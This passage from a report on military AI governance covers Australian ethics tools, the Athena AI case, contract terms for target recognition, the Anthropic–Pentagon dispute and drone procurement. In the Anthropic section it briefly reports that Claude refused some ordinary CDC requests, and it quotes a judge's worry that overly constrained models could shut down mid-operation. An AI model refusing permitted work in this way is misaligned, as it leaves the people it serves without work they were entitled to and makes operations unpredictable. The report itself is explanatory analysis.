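The first is a checklist. A team describes the military context, the decisions the AI will support, and how the AI will work with its operators, including safeguards against misuse. The team also explains which ethical and legal frameworks it will use, brings in experts, and chooses suitable methods for verification and validation.

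Context comes first because the stakes vary widely. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) lists military examples ranging from autonomous weapons and software that distinguishes combatants from civilians to supply vehicles behind the lines and record-keeping systems.

The second tool is a risk matrix, in which the team records each ethical issue, how serious it would be to ignore it, what the team will do about it, and who is responsible. Each action has a deadline and an intended outcome, so the matrix also works as a project plan.

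The third is a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, for projects whose ethical risk is above a certain threshold. The contractor writes it to explain how the product will meet the defence department's legal and ethical requirements. The plan lets officials see the work while the contractor can still change the design, and it provides information for the legal review of a new weapon. Like an assurance case, the plan depends on the quality of its evidence.

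### Athena AI

The best-known example of this approach is Athena AI, Australian software that helps commanders identify objects protected by the laws of war, such as hospitals. A 2022 case study by Tara Roberson and colleagues describes its development in an industry-led, government-funded project.

An entry in the matrix for such a system might look like this:

| Column | Invented entry |
|---|---|
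| Issue | The software may not recognise hospitals in countries missing from its training images |
| Risk if ignored | High, because a commander could attack an unmarked clinic |
| Action | Test it on images from three new countries |
| Outcome | A detection rate for each country, shown to the commander |
| Responsible | The company's head of testing |

Athena AI's most important design feature is that it looks for what a commander must not attack, and leaves the decision to attack with the commander. This makes some errors less dangerous than they would be in software that picks targets. If Athena AI mistakes a warehouse for a hospital, the commander may lose a legitimate target, but nobody dies because of the mistake. Missing a real hospital is much worse, particularly if the commander assumes that anything the software hasn't marked can be attacked. A good interface would therefore show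 that an unmarked building has not been cleared for attack.

Roberson and colleagues argue for building ethics into a system throughout its development. But their article is a short reflection on one project, written partly by people who worked on it. Nobody built a second version without the ethical advice, so it is hard to tell which features the advice produced, or whether those features made the software safer.

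A reflection of this kind also can't show whether commanders make fewer mistakes with Athena AI than without it. Suppose a commander's staff can identify 90 of 100 protected buildings by themselves, and the software can identify 95. If the staff keep checking as carefully as before, and their errors are independent of the software's, together they will find more than 99. If they stop checking, the total falls to 95. In an unfamiliar country where the software finds only 80, staff who had come to depend on it would do worse than if they had never had it. The Australian checklist covers how operators and AI work together, but only an experiment with real staff could show which of these results to expect.

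### What Australia requires in 2026

None of the three tools appears to be compulsory. Australia must review the legality of new weapons because it is a party to Additional Protocol I, but its defence department's March 2026 AI policy has no operational standard, as The Cove complained. The federal government's 2024 AI policy for its own agencies exempted the defence portfolio.

It is unclear whether the duty of legal review covers software like Athena AI. Article 36 applies to a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Athena AI is not a weapon, but it could be part of a new method if it leads a commander to change how an army chooses its targets. Britain has had to consider a similar question, and the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record a recommendation that future AI toolkits include guidance on these legal reviews.

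### Who can stop a project?

In Britain, officials can refuse to approve a project, and projects with higher risk ratings go to more senior officials. A RAISO can also block AI from abroad by declining to accept that it meets British policy. If a system is causing severe harm, or is about to have a serious negative impact, JSP 936 requires a halt until people can manage the risk, but it doesn't specify who must order the halt. The RAISO is an obvious candidate, but doesn't assure individual systems and might not see the evidence in time.

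The Australian tools do not themselves give anyone a veto. A contract could require an assurance plan and let officials reject a poor one, and lawyers could stop a weapon that fails its legal review. Otherwise the project's ordinary managers decide, and they usually want it to succeed.

Australia has been more open than Britain about its tools. Its checklist, matrix and assurance plan template are public, as is an account of a named system. Britain publishes its directive, minutes from its ethics panel and the summary of the RAISOs' statements, but not the risk assessment toolkit or the statements themselves. Neither country regularly publishes test results for particular systems.

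Neither country appears to have named a project that failed an ethical assessment. Teams may be fixing problems early or dropping bad ideas before anyone assesses them, or the assessments may be too easy to pass. The UK Ministry of Defence could help outsiders tell which by asking each organisation to count the projects it had refused, halted or substantially changed because of ethical risk, and then publishing the totals with a few anonymous examples. This should be possible because the annual statements are supposed to rest on evidence that auditors can check.

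## How do purchasing rules and contracts secure trust?

An army that pays for "reliable target recognition" can enforce very little unless the contract defines the phrase. If the software mistakes an ambulance for a rocket launcher, the supplier can reply that it identified nearly everything else correctly. The buyer has the most power to prevent this before signing, while companies are still competing for the work. After signing, officials may discover that they have no right to see the test results or refuse an update.

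### Turning "reliable" into contract terms

For the invented munition that hunts rocket launchers, the contract might include these terms:

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Requirement | In open desert by day, the software recognises at least 90 percent of launchers and mistakes fewer than 2 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for launchers. |
| Test condition | An independent tester shows it 29 launchers and 1,497 civilian vehicles that the supplier has never seen. It must make no mistakes. |
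| Data access | The buyer receives every test result and a description of the training data, and may inspect the data after a failure. |
| Update rule | The supplier reports every change. The buyer installs a new version only after it passes the same test with new vehicles. |
| Remedy | The supplier corrects a failure within 60 days at its own cost. If it can't, the buyer may cancel and recover the cost of a replacement. |

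These are the smallest samples that would show each rate with 95 percent confidence if no mistakes are allowed. A supplier would probably object to the test, because software that misidentified only 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000, half the rate the contract allows, would still fail about 78 percent of the time. Before they see any results, the two sides therefore need to agree on how many mistakes to allow.

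The update rule matters as much as the original test. Without it, the supplier in the ambulance case could have passed with version 4.0 and then delivered version 4.1, which misidentified 20 vehicles in 1,000. Under this contract, version 4.1 would almost certainly have failed testing before it reached a commander.

Data access is often the hardest term to negotiate, because training data can be a company's most valuable secret. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Pentagon's strategies for acquiring intellectual property in AI as "conflicted". Demanding full access may deter good companies, but with too little access, only the original supplier can diagnose a fault. One compromise is to let an independent tester inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement.

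In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War told programme managers to insist on interfaces that let other companies connect their own components without the main contractor's help. An army could then replace a poor recogniser without replacing the munition, although it would have to test the new combination.

A contractual remedy compensates the buyer but doesn't settle who is responsible for a death. In the United States, a precise contract can protect the supplier. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned after a helicopter crash, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose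 their error rates. But officials who forget to specify how the software should treat ambulances may bear much of the responsibility.

### The Pentagon's guides for buyers

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, published guidelines in 2021 for the companies and officials working on its AI projects. The guidelines are mainly questions about three stages of a project.

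During planning, the team has to define the task, choose measures of success and a baseline, and establish who owns the data. It also has to identify who is responsible for the mission, consider possible harms, and decide how to return to an earlier system if the new one fails. During development, a vendor should be able to explain how it will prevent tampering, who can change the system, and how users and auditors can check the results. After deployment, the team has to keep checking that the system still suits its task and data.

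The question about a baseline is especially useful. Without a baseline, officials might be impressed by a recogniser that finds 90 percent of launchers, even if analysts find 97 percent in the same images. But the guidelines don't set a minimum level of performance, so a vendor could answer every question honestly and still deliver a poor recogniser. The answers protect the buyer only if they are written into the contract.

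The Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office released in 2023, builds on DIU's questions. Its assessment helps a project team identify concerns, plan a response to each and record progress throughout the system's life. The toolkit also directs the team to templates and testing tools. It is voluntary and mainly for officials, so what a vendor has to provide depends on what the team requests.

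The Pentagon does not appear to have cancelled either document, but it is unclear how many teams still use them. Neither the January strategy nor the June White House memorandum mentions them, although the strategy's order to realign existing AI guidance presumably covers both. The GAO's survey of ten projects suggests that teams often fail to turn such guidance into requirements.

The strategy added two "primary" criteria for choosing AI models. The first is speed, which requires vendors to make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. The second is "model objectivity", for which officials had 90 days to create benchmarks. Dalton, a critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem.

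Neither criterion measures whether a model does its military job well, and the first leaves little time to test this, since thorough trials can easily take a month. Officials could save time by testing new models on low-risk office work first, but they would still need separate evidence before using a model to recommend targets.

### Who can check a supplier's claims?

Britain requires suppliers to provide evidence about their AI, but many officials lack the expertise to judge that evidence. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of government guidance and interviews with 15 officials and industry representatives. It found no authoritative, independent body that could inspect and approve AI systems for defence. Some interviewees saw a conflict of interest when suppliers vouched for the safety of their own products.

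Who can check these claims depends on the organisation. British intelligence agencies adopted AI early and do most of their own checks. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has released software that sends each model's documentation through a technical review and a policy review. The armed forces have long experience of testing equipment, but interviewees described the forces' ability to assure AI as "nascent" and considered outside help "critical".

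According to Karner and colleagues, outside firms that test a system often can't see its training data or learn how the military plans to use it. Security clearances narrow the choice of firms, and no certification scheme helps officials tell the good ones from the bad. A ministry that lacks the expertise to judge a recogniser may therefore struggle to judge the company that tested it.

Some buyers don't ask for evidence at all. The study found that procurement staff may not know what they can request, and that some people assume any system the government has bought must already have passed the government's checks. If the supplier and the ministry each rely on the other to test the recogniser, it may go untested.

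One interviewee proposed that the government set the criteria and thresholds, contractors provide evidence that they meet them, and the government then validate the result, either itself or through a third party. This is probably the best arrangement, because the ministry wouldn't have to repeat every test. But someone in government would still have to choose the thresholds, and Britain's directive on military AI leaves those to individual teams.

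Britain's Defence AI Centre has also created a "Model Arena", where suppliers compete to show how well their models perform military tasks. This is a good way to compare models, but Karner and colleagues warn that it is harder to use for testing AI inside a larger system. An image-recognition model could win with clear images and then fail with images from a munition's vibrating camera.

The study is small and covers policing and intelligence as well as defence. Some interviewees came from industry and may profit if the assurance market grows. However, officials themselves made many of the complaints about the government's lack of skills, which makes those complaints somewhat more credible.

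### Trusting the supplier

In American purchasing, "trust" now also means confidence that a supplier will not restrict or disable what it has sold. This is different from confidence that the product works. A company could give up all control over its software and still deliver a recogniser that identifies ambulances as targets, while another could deliver excellent software but forbid the military to use it for certain tasks.

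The January strategy gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment until July 8 to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, to stop suppliers from limiting lawful military uses. Defense One (2026) explains that a use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general.

The clause limits what a supplier can forbid but leaves the Pentagon's own rules in place. An autonomous weapon, for example, would still need the approvals required by Directive 3000.09. Officials can change or waive the Pentagon's rules themselves, but they would have to renegotiate a supplier's restrictions.

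The wording also has to make clear who may use what. Dalton worried that contractors might claim a right to use the Pentagon's intelligence data for any lawful purpose. The strategy is only about the military's use of a company's models, so careful drafting should prevent such a claim.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The policy led to a legal dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed.

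In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth gave it three days to drop them as well. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. Its rival OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

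**The Pentagon's case** is that elected leaders and the military, not a company, should decide how to fight within the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. Officials also feared that restrictions could make a model fail during an operation. Their lawyers cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

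Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its restrictions were contract terms, and it had no technical means to enforce them or to see directly how the military used Claude.

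The courts have disagreed. Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, which led to two cases. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the wider bans. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised the government in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked.

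On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

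Both courts considered how unpredictable AI models are. Lin treated the fact that every such model is a black box as a reason not to single out Anthropic. However, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the appeal hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, could justify the designation.

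On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

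A compromise on reliability may be possible. A careful buyer should want to know when a supplier thinks its model isn't ready for a task. A contract could require the supplier to list every use for which it lacks evidence of reliability, and require officials to produce that evidence before approving such a use. The government would still make the final decision. This would not satisfy Anthropic on surveillance, because that objection is about rights and would remain even if Claude never made a mistake.

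### What the White House requires of suppliers

In June the White House issued NSPM-11, a memorandum that requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this "through contractual clauses or other means". For example, an agency could run the software on its own computers, refuse licences that require the supplier's server, and approve each update itself.

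This rule limits what a company is able to do, not what it has the right to forbid, which is the subject of the "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic could not remotely disable the version of Claude that it supplied to the Pentagon, so the dispute was mainly about a promise in a contract, and a rule against remote switches would not have resolved it.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, including work they do as subcontractors. Agencies can terminate for convenience without alleging a breach, but they normally pay for work already done. They can also terminate for default if the company has failed to do what it promised, and the company may then owe the extra cost of a replacement. Refusing new terms does not in itself breach the old ones, so default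 might be hard to prove in a dispute like Anthropic's.

An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year each where national security requires them. The agency must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the termination order as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is probably its main purpose, but its wording is broader. The policies also require AI to be reliable, so an agency could use the order against a company that repeatedly delivered systems that didn't work.

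The rule on supplier control could make some accidents harder to prevent. Suppose a company discovers that its latest update causes a munition to misidentify ambulances as launchers. The company should not be able to switch off an army's weapons during a battle, but someone has to act quickly. A good contract would require the company to warn the army within hours and would name an officer with the authority to suspend the update.

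### Buying drones by the thousand

The Pentagon launched Replicator in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It reportedly had hundreds by the deadline. The programme relied heavily on designs that companies had already developed, such as the Switchblade 600. This saved time but gave officials less chance to influence a design before they bought it.

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's work to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command. In July 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems and defences against them (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). That September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. After each change, the new managers need the old test records and need to know who accepted which risks.

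*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants the command to "fuse procurement with operations". Frontline units would have more say over money and work directly with companies to adapt their drones. Congress would have to pass a law to establish the command fully. But Vincent later reported that, according to a November memo from the team setting up the command, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass one.

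Operators know when a drone is too heavy or loses its signal too easily, so giving them more control over purchases should prevent some bad ones. The risk is that the organisation under pressure to field drones would also decide whether they are good enough. The command's approved mission includes building drones rapidly and "winning the cost exchange", but doesn't mention testing or reliability. An independent tester therefore needs the power to delay a purchase, or at least a guaranteed chance to report before the command pays.

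Buying in bulk means that some checks require testing a smaller share of the order. If testers pick the drones at random, showing 90 percent reliability takes 29 trials without a failure, which uses less than 1 percent of a batch of 5,000. A batch ten times larger would need almost the same number of trials.

However, all the drones may share a software fault that those tests don't reveal. A faulty update could also affect all 5,000 within a day, so a contract for a large fleet should let the buyer install updates on a few drones first and reverse them quickly.

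### Should armies learn by fielding?

The January strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation". Troops would receive AI systems early and report problems within days, and companies would release improvements faster than an enemy could adapt. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

There are good arguments for this approach. No test range can fully reproduce a determined enemy, and a drone that takes five years to perfect may be obsolete by the time it arrives. Delay can also kill people, for example if soldiers have to clear a minefield by hand because a useful vehicle is still in trials. If drones are cheap, an army can afford to lose some to learn why they fail.

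But an army learns only from failures it notices. It can easily count drone crashes, but it may record the destruction of a civilian lorry as a success. Rare faults are also likely to stay hidden in a small first batch and then cause repeated harm once the army buys thousands of drones.

Noticing a failure doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it, as the US Navy's unreliable mine-clearing drone boat shows. The January strategy gives managers a reason to overlook problems, because future funding will depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and on its effect on missions. Heavy use can be a sign of over-trust, so a popular but unreliable targeting tool might receive more money.

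The case for fielding first is therefore strongest when failures are visible and harm mainly the equipment. An army can reasonably use early missions to learn about a drone's range, battery or resistance to jamming. It should require much more evidence before letting the drone choose targets, because civilians would be harmed by its mistakes without having agreed to the experiment.

A contract can make autonomous targeting conditional on performance in the field. The army might order 500 drones that attack only targets an operator has selected, with an option to buy 5,000 more. During the first missions, the drones could record which targets they would have chosen by themselves, and independent analysts could compare those choices with what was there. The army would enable autonomous targeting only if the error rate was below the limit in the contract, and the supplier would lose the larger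 order if it concealed a failure.
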